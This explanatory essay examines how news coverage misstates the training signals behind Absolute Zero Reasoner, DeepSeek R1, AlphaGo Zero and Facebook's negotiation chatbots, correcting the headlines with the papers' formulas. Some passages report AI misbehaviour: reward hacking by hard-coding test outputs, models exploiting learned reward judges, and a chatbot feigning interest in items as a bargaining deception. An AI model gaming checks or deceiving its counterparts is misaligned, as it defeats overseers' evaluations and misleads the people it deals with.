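# How press descriptions misstate what training signal an AI system received

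## What a training signal is, and what a report on one should say

A training signal is the information that changes an AI model during training: the data the model imitates and the scores its outputs receive. Most people learn about it from news stories, which routinely state what a system learned from, what earned it a reward and how much human supervision it had. The technical papers behind those stories often record something else. Saying that a program "taught itself" can make its training seem more autonomous than it was, while saying that a chatbot only predicts the next word can make the chatbot seem simpler than it is, though how fair that second description is remains in dispute.

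In January 2026, the technology magazine WIRED reported on a system called Absolute Zero Reasoner, and the discussion site Slashdot reposted the story as *AI Models Are Starting To Learn By Asking Themselves Questions*. The headline is true but mildly misleading. A language model writes its own programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and the results change the model. But the headline omits that the model had already been trained before this process began, and that the researchers had already written the formula that grades its questions.

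*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the model attempt each of its own puzzles several times. A puzzle scores 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Otherwise it scores 1 minus the success rate, so a puzzle solved once in eight tries scores 0.875, and one solved seven times in eight scores 0.125. The model writes the puzzles in the programming language Python, which also checks the answers. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one in the proper format scores −0.5, and a malformed one scores −1. WIRED wrote of a model "figuring out interesting questions to ask itself", where "interesting" means hard but not impossible, under a rule that people wrote.

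Below the headline, WIRED's reporting was good. It named the starting model, Qwen, an open-source language model, described the code check, and warned that the method so far works only on problems that are easy to check. The headline's exaggeration was already in the researchers' own paper, where a caption announces top results "with ZERO DATA", by which they mean no outside problems or answers at this stage. Their results show how much the earlier stage of training mattered. They ran the same procedure on two versions of Qwen of the same size, one general and one specialised in computer code. The code version started 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

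### Imitation, labels and reward

A neural network is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to raise or lower a chosen quantity, called the objective. Types of training differ in where the information for each adjustment comes from.

Raw data is the source of training signal that takes the least work to prepare. Developers show the model the beginning of an existing sentence, have it guess the next piece, and adjust the parameters to make the actual next piece more likely. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the answer. In supervised learning, someone has to prepare the answers, such as the label "cat" for a photograph or a good reply to a question.

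Reinforcement learning can work without an answer key. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Nathan Lambert gives the example of a thermostat in *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models. The program receives a positive reward while the room stays near the target temperature, but nobody tells it when to switch the heater on. Over many rounds it learns a rule, such as switching the heater on below 70 degrees Fahrenheit and off otherwise.

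When a system is trained with reward, somebody chooses what the reward measures. "Taught itself" sounds plausible because the system learns from behaviour it produces, and nobody has to show it what to do.

### The stages of a modern language model

Chatbot developers use all of these, more or less in order. Pretraining comes first and is pure imitation. The developers cut text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each position the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss, which is the quantity that training lowers, is

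L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that really stood at position t. If the model had given that token a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Confident mistakes are expensive, so the parameters move toward whatever helps with the guessing, which includes grammar, facts and the usual next step in a calculation. Lambert puts the typical amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

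Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised learning on demonstrations, which are questions paired with the kind of reply the developers want. As Lambert explains in the RLHF Book, the loss is the same next-token formula as before. Only the text differs, because someone has picked it to show an assistant at work. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method led to ChatGPT, had about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, had about a million.

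Demonstrations run out where people can recognise quality more easily than they can produce it. It is easy to judge which of two poems is better, Lambert observes, and hard to write a masterpiece. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgements into a reward. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many of these choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, ties the scores to the choices:

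P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers A. A difference of 3 would make it 95 per cent, and equal scores would make it 50 per cent. If the person chose A, the reward model's loss on this pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 per cent, so a score has meaning only relative to another score.

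Then the chatbot itself goes back into training. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the chatbot's parameters move to raise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how heavily the developers penalise the chatbot for drifting away from what it was.

A report that "humans rewarded the chatbot" leaves out that, in that last step, a model trained on people's choices does the scoring. Even the choices may not come from people, since Lambert notes that much of the "human feedback" is now AI feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek, in building its R1 model, trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had judged. The reward model also only approximates what users like. Lambert warns that if developers rely on it too heavily, answers get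 longer because length scores well, and models tell users what they want to hear.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, which an automatic check computes. To train DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, for example, Guo and colleagues started with a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, skipped training on demonstrations, and gave the model problems whose answers a program could check. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for setting out the reasoning and answer in the required format. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and the training procedure scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation.

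If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, ignoring the format part, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

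R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its solutions also grew longer, it began checking its own steps, and at one point in training it suddenly began to write "wait" far more often. The reward did not specify any of these behaviours. They were emergent in the sense that the developers had not specifically aimed for them, but the training still produced them, because correct answers earned the reward and checking one's work yields more correct answers. Pretraining also contributed. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model had already been trained on a large amount of written-out reasoning, which reinforcement learning could then select and strengthen.

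Some press reports described the training signal correctly. Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*) and Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) both reported that correct answers earned the reward. Science News added that the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Reporters can still confuse R1-Zero with R1. R1-Zero had pretraining and verifiable rewards. R1 also had thousands of worked examples in a conversational style, a further round of supervised learning, and a last stage of reinforcement learning that mixed automatic checks with reward models. "It learned to reason by trial and error alone" is roughly true of R1-Zero's post-training but not of R1's, and it is false of both models if "alone" covers pretraining, which took far more computing. Lambert puts post-training at about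 5 per cent of R1's total computing, 147,000 hours of processor time against 2.8 million, though that share has been growing across the industry.

### What "trained to" can mean

When a reporter writes that a company trained its AI to do something, the reporter may be referring to any of four facts, only two of which are about training.

A model may show a behaviour because its training data contained examples of it. A model whose pretraining text included many chess games, for example, can continue a chess game whether or not anyone meant it to.

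The behaviour may instead have earned a score, but that score may not reflect what the developers wanted. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning. DeepSeek did not want this, but the reward did not penalise it. For R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, and accepted slightly worse performance to make the text readable.

A model may also do something because a prompt told it to. A prompt guides one run and leaves the parameters unchanged. The standard example, given in Lambert's lecture, is a standing instruction that begins "You are a helpful, harmless assistant". Deleting that instruction leaves the model exactly as it was before. People use "learn" for both prompting and training, and readers can confuse the two even when the reporting is sound. Under the Slashdot post about Absolute Zero, one commenter asked whether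 language models could now take on lasting changes, or whether this one would start from scratch as soon as the user reset the session. In the excerpt at the top of the page, WIRED had written that the system refines the original model, which means the changes last.

Prompting and training are not entirely separate, because developers also use prompts during training. DeepSeek put every problem in a template that instructed the model to reason first and then answer. Rewarding the model for following this instruction changed its parameters, which the instruction alone would not have done.

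Press reports can also misdescribe tests. In a test scenario, researchers put a finished or nearly finished model into an invented situation, often with a long prompt that sets out a role, a goal and some events, and observe what it does. The model's behaviour is evidence about the effects of its training, but the situation was not part of that training. If the researchers wrote a goal into the prompt, the model's pursuit of that goal does not reveal a hidden wish.

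The last possibility is that the reporter may be passing on somebody's interpretation of what the system wants. Scientists do this as readily as journalists. Guo and colleagues describe a passage in which R1-Zero breaks off a calculation with "Wait, wait" as an "aha moment", a phrase from the model's own output. Zhao and colleagues found some worrying reasoning in a version of their system built on a Llama model and named it the "uh-oh moment". Anyone can read the output, but whether any insight or ill intent lay behind it is a separate and much harder question.

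### Why a correct reward does not give the goal

Even if a story describes the reward exactly, that doesn't show that the system wants the reward or what the reward measures.

The best-known argument for this is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) by Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would choose reward and no pizza over pizza and no reward. Many people expect very capable systems to turn out this way, but Turner strongly disagrees. In the training methods at issue, reward is a number in an update rule, and it strengthens whatever computation came before it. The trained system is the result of all that strengthening, and it need not seek reward.

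In a variation on Lambert's thermostat, the program has a clock as well as a thermometer, and it is trained in a house that is cold from six to nine every morning and warm for the rest of the day. It could learn to turn on the heater when the thermometer reads cold, or to turn it on from six to nine. Neither rule refers to reward, but both earn the same reward in training, so the record of rewards can't show which one the program learned. On a warm morning, the thermometer rule would leave the heater off, while the clock rule would turn it on.

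In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the claim to "model-free policy gradient" methods, such as PPO, which adjust behaviour directly from rewards without building a model of the world to plan with. One critic replied that this class is narrow and largely obsolete, that it covers neither humans nor language models, and that reward is the target for both. The part of this reply about algorithms is hard to reconcile with the record, since OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT and DeepSeek's method for R1 is a simplified relative of PPO. A stronger argument for the critic's view is that a language model has read a great deal about training and grading. If it can work out how a grader will mark its answer, it might come to aim at the mark, whichever algorithm was used to train it.

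Cases of "reward hacking" fit the critic's view but do not prove it. For example, a model may pass a software test without solving the problem by writing the expected outputs straight into its program. Turner has answered that such a model has found an unintended solution to the task, which is not the same as seeking reward for its own sake. That seems correct, but the model could be doing both.

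A reporter does not have to settle what the model wants. "The company rewarded the model for correct answers" is a claim that somebody can check against code and documents. "The model wants to be right" and "the model wants its reward" are both hypotheses about what it would do outside training, so they need evidence from outside training, preferably from situations like the pizza example, in which doing the task and earning the reward require different actions.

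### Five questions for any story

The following questions distinguish what the record can show about a system's training from what someone has added. The answers are for Absolute Zero Reasoner.

1. **What data did the model learn from?** The text of Qwen's pretraining, and after that, puzzles that the model wrote itself.
2. **What earned a score?** Puzzles that the model could solve sometimes but not always, correct solutions, and proper format.
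3. **Who set the score?** The researchers wrote the formulas and a computer applied them. Nobody graded individual answers by hand.
4. **What was only in the prompt or the test?** The request for variety. The researchers' prompt shows the model some of its earlier puzzles and tells it to write different ones, which a reader could easily mistake for curiosity.
5. **What is inference?** That the model finds some questions interesting, that it learns "in a more human way", as WIRED put it, and that the approach could lead to superintelligence, as Zilong Zheng, one of the researchers, suggested to the magazine.

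## AlphaGo Zero and the claim that a system taught itself

Game-playing programs learned from their own games long before a language model wrote its own puzzles. The most famous is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind, Alphabet's London AI company, published in October 2017. It plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and try to surround the most territory. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, trained on human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

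AlphaGo Zero is one of the systems that the phrase "taught itself" describes best. It was trained without human games, and nobody intervened once training had begun, but people supplied the rules, the reward, the search procedure and the design of the network. The phrase was much less accurate when it was used again in 2025 for DeepSeek's language models.

### How AlphaGo Zero trained

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program's single neural network, which takes in the board and its recent history and gives two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, v, forecasts the result for the player whose turn it is, with 1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss. The network's parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are noise.

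Before each move, the program combines the network with a tree search, a procedure written by DeepMind's programmers for looking ahead through possible continuations. The search runs 1,600 simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play, at every step taking the move with the highest sum of two numbers. The first is the average forecast from the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The second is a bonus that is larger for moves the network rates as likely and shrinks as the search tries the move more often. When the simulation reaches a position the search has not yet examined, the network evaluates it, and that forecast updates the averages for all the moves that led there.

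The program then counts the visits to each move. If 1,120 of the 1,600 simulations began with move A, 320 with B and 160 with C, the search probabilities, π, are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves at random in these proportions so that the games cover a variety of positions. After that, it plays the most visited move.

When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. For every position in the game the program has now stored the search probabilities π and the eventual result z, from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss

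l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts. Suppose the network gave v = 0.6, a fairly confident prediction of a win. If the player won, the term is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56.

The second term pulls the network's move probabilities toward the search's. It multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the results and reverses the sign. If the network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the term would be 1.15. If it matched the search's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the term would be 0.80, the lowest value possible for this π.

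The last term adds up the squares of all the parameters and multiplies the sum by c, which DeepMind set at 0.0001. It is not specific to Go and discourages very large parameters, which often go with memorising the training games instead of learning from them.

The middle term of the loss is essentially a language model's pretraining loss, with the search's move probabilities as the target instead of the next word. The search looks ahead, so it usually picks stronger moves than the network would alone, and training the network to imitate those moves improves it. The better network then makes the next search stronger. DeepMind also tested each new version of the network in 400 games against the best version so far, and used the new version to generate more training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of the test games.

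AlphaGo Zero did teach itself in a sense, but it learned partly from a search algorithm that people wrote.

For the first AlphaGo, DeepMind trained one network by supervised learning to predict human experts' moves, then improved it with reinforcement learning. It trained a second network to predict the winner, using games that the first network played against itself. Self-play was therefore already part of the method in 2016, and AlphaGo Zero dropped the initial training on human moves.

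Silver and colleagues measured how much that starting point mattered. They trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on games from an online Go server. They used almost the same loss, but set π to 1 for the human expert's move and 0 for every other move. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human players' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

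### What the reports said

The coverage got the central fact right. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* explained that earlier versions had imitated 100,000 amateur games and that AlphaGo Zero skipped this step. It also described the tree search well, including how the results of each search feed into the next. The article made clear, as its headline did not, that the program had the rules from the beginning and that a specific procedure improved its play.

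The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* described the reward more exactly. It reported that the program starts with the rules and a "reward function", which gives a point for a win and takes one away for a loss. This explains the training signal in plain language, but the article did not describe the search's part in training, and its headline said the AI had not been taught.

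Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* likewise mentioned the rules and "feedback in the form of winning" in its text, but its headline implied that the program had received neither. It also reported that the program learned from "a million random moves", which is wrong. Play was random only at the start, and the three-day run produced 4.9 million whole games. The article included a useful caution from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, that the program had played vastly more games than Lee Sedol did to become a champion.

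According to Scientific American's *AI versus AI*, the program "learned without supervision". In everyday English this suggests that nobody was watching, while to a specialist it suggests that nobody provided answers to copy. No person did, but the program's search provided a target for every position. The same article quoted Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who doubted that the method would work for problems without "a clear objective function". The reader learns from his remark that AlphaGo Zero had an objective, which somebody had defined.

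The language these outlets used came from DeepMind. The research paper has "without Human Knowledge" in its title and "AlphaGo becomes its own teacher" in its abstract. In *AlphaGo Zero*, a post published on DeepMind's website the same day, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program learns "tabula rasa", Latin for a blank slate. They were more careful about "no human input", which they called a long-standing ambition of AI research. They described the program as a significant step toward that ambition, whereas Axios's headline reported it as achieved.

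### What people supplied

Silver and colleagues list what DeepMind built into AlphaGo Zero. The program had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used at the end of the game and also during the search, to work out what position each imagined move would produce. The network's input was shaped like a 19 by 19 board. Because a Go position is equivalent when rotated or reflected, the designers also added rotated and reflected copies of positions to the training data.

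Even the reward required a decision. Go already has winners and losers, so DeepMind had far less to decide than a company choosing what counts as a helpful answer from a chatbot. But the scoring rules that people use give no clear result if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, and a program that begins with random moves will produce many such games. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that gives a definite score for any final position, and used Chinese rules for tournament and evaluation games.

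Other choices were less specific to Go. The network's design came from image recognition, and the team tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run. Silver and colleagues tested different network designs on the same set of games. Replacing the older kind of network with the newer one added more than 600 points of Elo, a scale of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Merging the original AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more.

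### Was it a blank slate?

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that "tabula rasa" was an overstatement. He sets out the question as a formula,

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have r and k at zero and a close to it, perhaps nothing more than a rule for adjusting parameters after a reward, and would get everything else from experience. In AlphaGo Zero none of the three is zero. The tree search is an algorithm that the program did not learn. The network has convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detector all over the board, so that a shape learned in one corner is recognisable in another. The rules and the board were there from the start.

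Marcus also compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games. That system received the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick movements, but no rules or tree search, so it was closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero was. He suspects that DeepMind tried it on Go and that it failed, but this is a guess about an unpublished experiment and deserves little weight. His observation that the team included a European Go champion also deserves little weight, because it doesn't show what the champion's knowledge contributed to the program.

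DeepMind's own results give him better support. After 40 days of training, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network choosing moves without any search was rated 3,055, slightly below the first AlphaGo of 2015. People wrote the search component, and removing it lowered the rating by more than 2,000 points, so the program did not get all its strength from experience. This gap doesn't measure search's whole contribution, because search had also shaped the network throughout training.

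The best reply is that Marcus and DeepMind were answering different questions. DeepMind claimed superhuman play without human examples and "given no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules", and the comparison with the human-trained network strongly supports the part about examples. Both players in that comparison had the same network design but different training signals, so the self-play version won because its signal was better than the one from human experts. The team had also removed knowledge that its rivals kept. Every earlier Go program, for example, barred players from filling in their own "eyes", the enclosed gaps that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to learn to avoid that mistake.

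Within two months, DeepMind had a successor to AlphaGo Zero, called AlphaZero, that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, using the same kind of search and the same loss (a draw counts as 0). That would be hard to explain if the search had contained much disguised Go expertise. Marcus answers that people still had to provide each game's rules and board, and that they left out the rotations and reflections for chess, where a turned board is a different position. He is right about this and about the limits of the result. Chess, shogi and Go are all two-player games in which both sides see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss, so success in them doesn't show that the same machinery would work on other problems.

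Headlines could have described AlphaGo Zero accurately as trained "without human games," which is about as short as the inaccurate "tabula rasa."

### "No humans required": DeepSeek in 2025

Reporters kept using the phrase "taught itself", including for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube and, in 2025, for DeepSeek's R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero. BGR published *Developers caught DeepSeek R1 having an aha moment on its own* in January 2025, when the models came out. The "aha moment" occurred in an intermediate version of R1-Zero, not in R1, though the article explained that the training used a reward system.

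A second round of stories followed in September, when Nature published a peer-reviewed account of the models. Lifeboat Foundation's *The AI model that teaches itself to think through problems*, a repost of a news story, had "no humans required" in its headline and reported that DeepSeek had taught R1 "to reason on its own without human input". The Indian newspaper The Hindu had a better headline, preserved in a Vision IAS news digest as *How the DeepSeek-R1 AI model was taught to teach itself to reason* (2025). Although clumsy, "taught to teach itself" implies that people had a role in teaching the model.

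The journal was more restrained. Nature (2025) referred to "minimal human input" on the contents page of that week's issue and mentioned that the model earned a high score for solving problems correctly. A Japanese press release from Nature Asia stated that R1's training included an additional stage under human supervision.

The peer-reviewed paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) confirms that fixed rules decided both of R1-Zero's rewards, one for accuracy and one for format. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known solution. For a programming problem, a computer ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model earned the format reward by placing its reasoning between one pair of markers, separate from the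 answer. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

The press's description is therefore partly right. During this stage, no person wrote solutions for R1-Zero to copy or graded its attempts, and the same was true of AlphaGo Zero. But "Zero" means something different in the two names. AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters, while R1-Zero started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text. *DeepSeek-R1* describes that text as ordinary web pages and e-books, and people wrote most of it. Some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may also have learned indirectly from other AI systems.

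R1-Zero could hardly have started from random parameters, as AlphaGo Zero did. When two random players play Go, one of them still wins, so AlphaGo Zero received a useful signal from its first game. A language model with random parameters produces gibberish, which doesn't solve mathematics problems. The contest that DeepSeek used to track progress, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Even a program that knew to guess a number in that range would have only a 1.6 per cent chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. R1-Zero's base model was right 15.6 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning began. If every problem were equally hard for it, 16 attempts would include at least one correct answer 93 per cent of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but still far higher than for random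 guessing.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, told Science News that the method needs a model that already makes decent guesses. Training then moves the correct answer from among the model's likely guesses to the top.

"Without human input" is even less accurate for R1, the model the headlines named. DeepSeek trained R1 on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and used human annotation to create training data for tasks, such as writing, that no automatic check can score reliably. It also trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because the model began to exploit them if trained on them for longer.

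In the published scores, these additions hardly changed the model's final mathematics result but greatly improved its replies. Accuracy on the mathematics contest fell from R1-Zero's 77.9 per cent to 59.0 after training on the first set of conversational examples, a drop DeepSeek attributes to the small size of that set. Further training brought it to 79.8 in the finished R1. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a rival, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6.

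As with AlphaGo Zero, the developers' own language encouraged the headlines. In the abstract of its January version, *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero as "naturally" emerging with "powerful and intriguing" reasoning. Nature's reviewers objected to some of this, and Scientific American reported that the team responded by describing the model in less humanlike terms. Much of this language remained in the published article, where Guo and colleagues write that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies" and attribute the steady growth in the length of its reasoning to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

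That last claim is hard to reconcile with the training details in the longer version of the paper. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Answer length and accuracy then both jumped, which the paper attributes to the new limit. Answers had already been getting longer, so the reward and the model do explain much of the trend, but the jump came after a person changed a setting.

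Researchers still disagree about how much of R1-Zero's reasoning was new. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over whether this kind of training improves reasoning or only helps a model find sooner what it could already produce. Sceptics point out that a trained model does much better than its base model when each gets one try at a problem, but can lose that advantage when each gets many, which suggests that the base model could already produce the good solutions. Wen and colleagues reply that a base model with many tries will reach some correct answers through bad reasoning, and that reinforcement learning does favour correct reasoning over lucky guesses. If they are right, R1-Zero learned more from its own attempts than the sceptics think. Even then, the first correct solutions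 that the reward strengthened came from a model that had learned to write by imitating people.

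## The Facebook chatbots said to have invented a language

AlphaGo Zero was rewarded only for winning, which did no harm because a Go program can win with moves that nobody understands. In 2017, Facebook's AI researchers also trained chatbots with a reward based only on results, but these chatbots had to get their results by talking, and Facebook wanted them to talk to people. In early runs the chatbots drifted away from English, and the researchers dealt with this before publishing the work. About six weeks after publication, news outlets around the world were reporting that Facebook had shut down machines that had invented their own language, but the researchers had carried on with the project.

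### Dividing books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes a bargaining game. Two players see the same five to seven objects, which are books, hats and balls, and have to agree on who gets what. Each player has a private list of values, which adds up to 10 points for the whole pile. The lists differ, and no split gives both players all 10. The players exchange typed messages until one of them declares a deal, and then each separately records the split. Both get 0 if their records conflict or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

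The researchers first paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play the game with each other, which produced 5,808 dialogues. They then used supervised learning to train a neural network to predict the words in these dialogues and the final split. The network had no pretraining on other text, so it learned all its English from these negotiations. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily when negotiating.

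One sample negotiation, between a later version of the chatbot and a person, shows how the points work. They had four books, two hats and a ball to divide. For the chatbot, each hat was worth 5 points and everything else was worth nothing. For the person, each book was worth 1, each hat 2 and the ball 2. The chatbot opened with "You can have the ball if I can have everything else", which would have given it 10 points and the person 2. The person refused, falsely claiming that the ball was worth nothing to them. The chatbot then asked for just the hats, and the person accepted. The chatbot got 10 points for the hats, and the person got 6 for the books and the ball.

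The chatbot had first asked for books it had no use for, so giving them up looked like a concession. Lewis and colleagues call this deception and report that nobody designed the behavior.

### What the reward left out

After the supervised stage came reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot negotiated with another copy of the network and received its points as the reward. Each word it had written then got a share of the credit:

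credit = 0.95^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here t is the word's position, T is the length of the dialogue, r is the chatbot's points and μ is its average from earlier negotiations. If μ were 6, a 10-point deal would give the last word a credit of +4 and a word twenty places earlier +1.43. A failed negotiation would give the last word −6, and training would make that word less likely in similar situations.

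The points in this formula depend only on the two recorded splits, not on whether the bots use English. If "hats to me to me to me" led both sides to record the same split as a grammatical sentence would have, it would earn the same points.

When the researchers updated both copies during this stage, the bots drifted away from human language. In the now-famous exchange, a bot called Bob wrote "i can i i everything else" and one called Alice answered "balls have zero to me to me to me", with many more repetitions. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reprints the exchange from The Atlantic. The Atlantic's reporter, Adrienne LaFrance, noticed that the bots did not seem to be getting anywhere, but a Facebook spokesperson told her that conversations like this did sometimes end in a deal.

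That is some evidence that the messages carried information. Two bots can split four books, two hats and a ball in 30 ways, so if they chose at random they would rarely record the same split. But the spokesperson gave no success rate, and the bots could also have got into the habit of using one split that needed little discussion.

Explanations of the code also differ. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the example of saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. The news site Quartz suggested that "iii" might stand for "want" or "orange", although the game had no oranges. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, thought it reasonable to call the system a language in the loose sense of "machine language", but doubted that it had the word and sentence structure of a human language.

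### The fix, and how the bots did against people

Lewis and colleagues made two changes to keep the chatbot close to English, though the reward was still based only on points. They let only one copy learn and kept the other fixed after supervised training. The fixed copy had learned from human dialogues and could not adapt to a private code, so the learner did better if it stayed intelligible. They also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

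These measures largely worked. The researchers checked how well each model predicted people's messages using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Perplexity was 5.47 after supervised training and 5.86 after reinforcement learning, a small rise that may partly reflect different bargaining tactics. When the researchers tested the chatbots on Mechanical Turk, few people seemed to realise they were talking to a machine.

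The researchers tested four versions of the chatbot. Two used "rollouts", in which the chatbot drafts ten possible messages, simulates how the conversation might continue after each, and sends the one with the best expected score. Rollouts happen while the chatbot is in use and do not change its parameters. In these results, a negotiation that ends without a deal scores 0.

| Version | Chatbot's average points | Human partner's average points | Negotiations ending in a deal |
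|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Two people playing each other averaged 6.0 points and reached a deal 80.1 per cent of the time. Facebook wrote in a post about the research that its best chatbot "matched" human negotiators. The version with both methods scored slightly higher than its human partners, but only because they also did badly. Reinforcement learning had raised the chatbot's average from 5.4 to 7.1 against the supervised model but lowered it from 4.7 to 4.3 against people. The chatbot had learned to repeat the same demand, which worked on a simulated partner that gave in easily, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

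### From a missing reward to a machine's decision

The first reports, such as *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), published on 14 June, the day of the announcement, were about bargaining. Within a week, reporters were writing about the language the bots were said to have invented. LaFrance (2017), in *An Artificial Intelligence Developed Its Own Non-Human Language*, correctly reported that the researchers had switched to a fixed supervised model to prevent the bots' language from drifting. The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) described the language as created "without human input", though the bots had learned every word of it from people.

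The idea that the chatbots had invented a language came from Facebook. Its post said the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", while the paper mentioned only "divergence from human language".

On 14 July, Fast Company's design site ran the article that most later stories drew on. The fact-checking site Snopes quotes it at length. The article includes a good short explanation from Batra: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." But it also called this a mistake in programming, which made a gap in the reward sound like faulty code. It described the bots as perhaps the most sophisticated negotiation software on the planet, and mislabelled the method a "generative adversarial network", a technique in which one network produces imitations and another tries to spot them. The shutdown story also began with this article. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing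 Languages That Humans Can't Understand* preserves the article's summary, in which researchers noticed the new language and "Then they stopped it."

The next day, Elon Musk warned American governors that AI was a threat to civilisation, and later that month he and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, argued about it in public. According to a timeline by BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, on 29 July the website Inquisitr published a version of the chatbot story that evoked the Terminator films. Tech Times followed on 30 July, and the Indian news agency IANS, citing Tech Times, spread the story to much of the Indian press.

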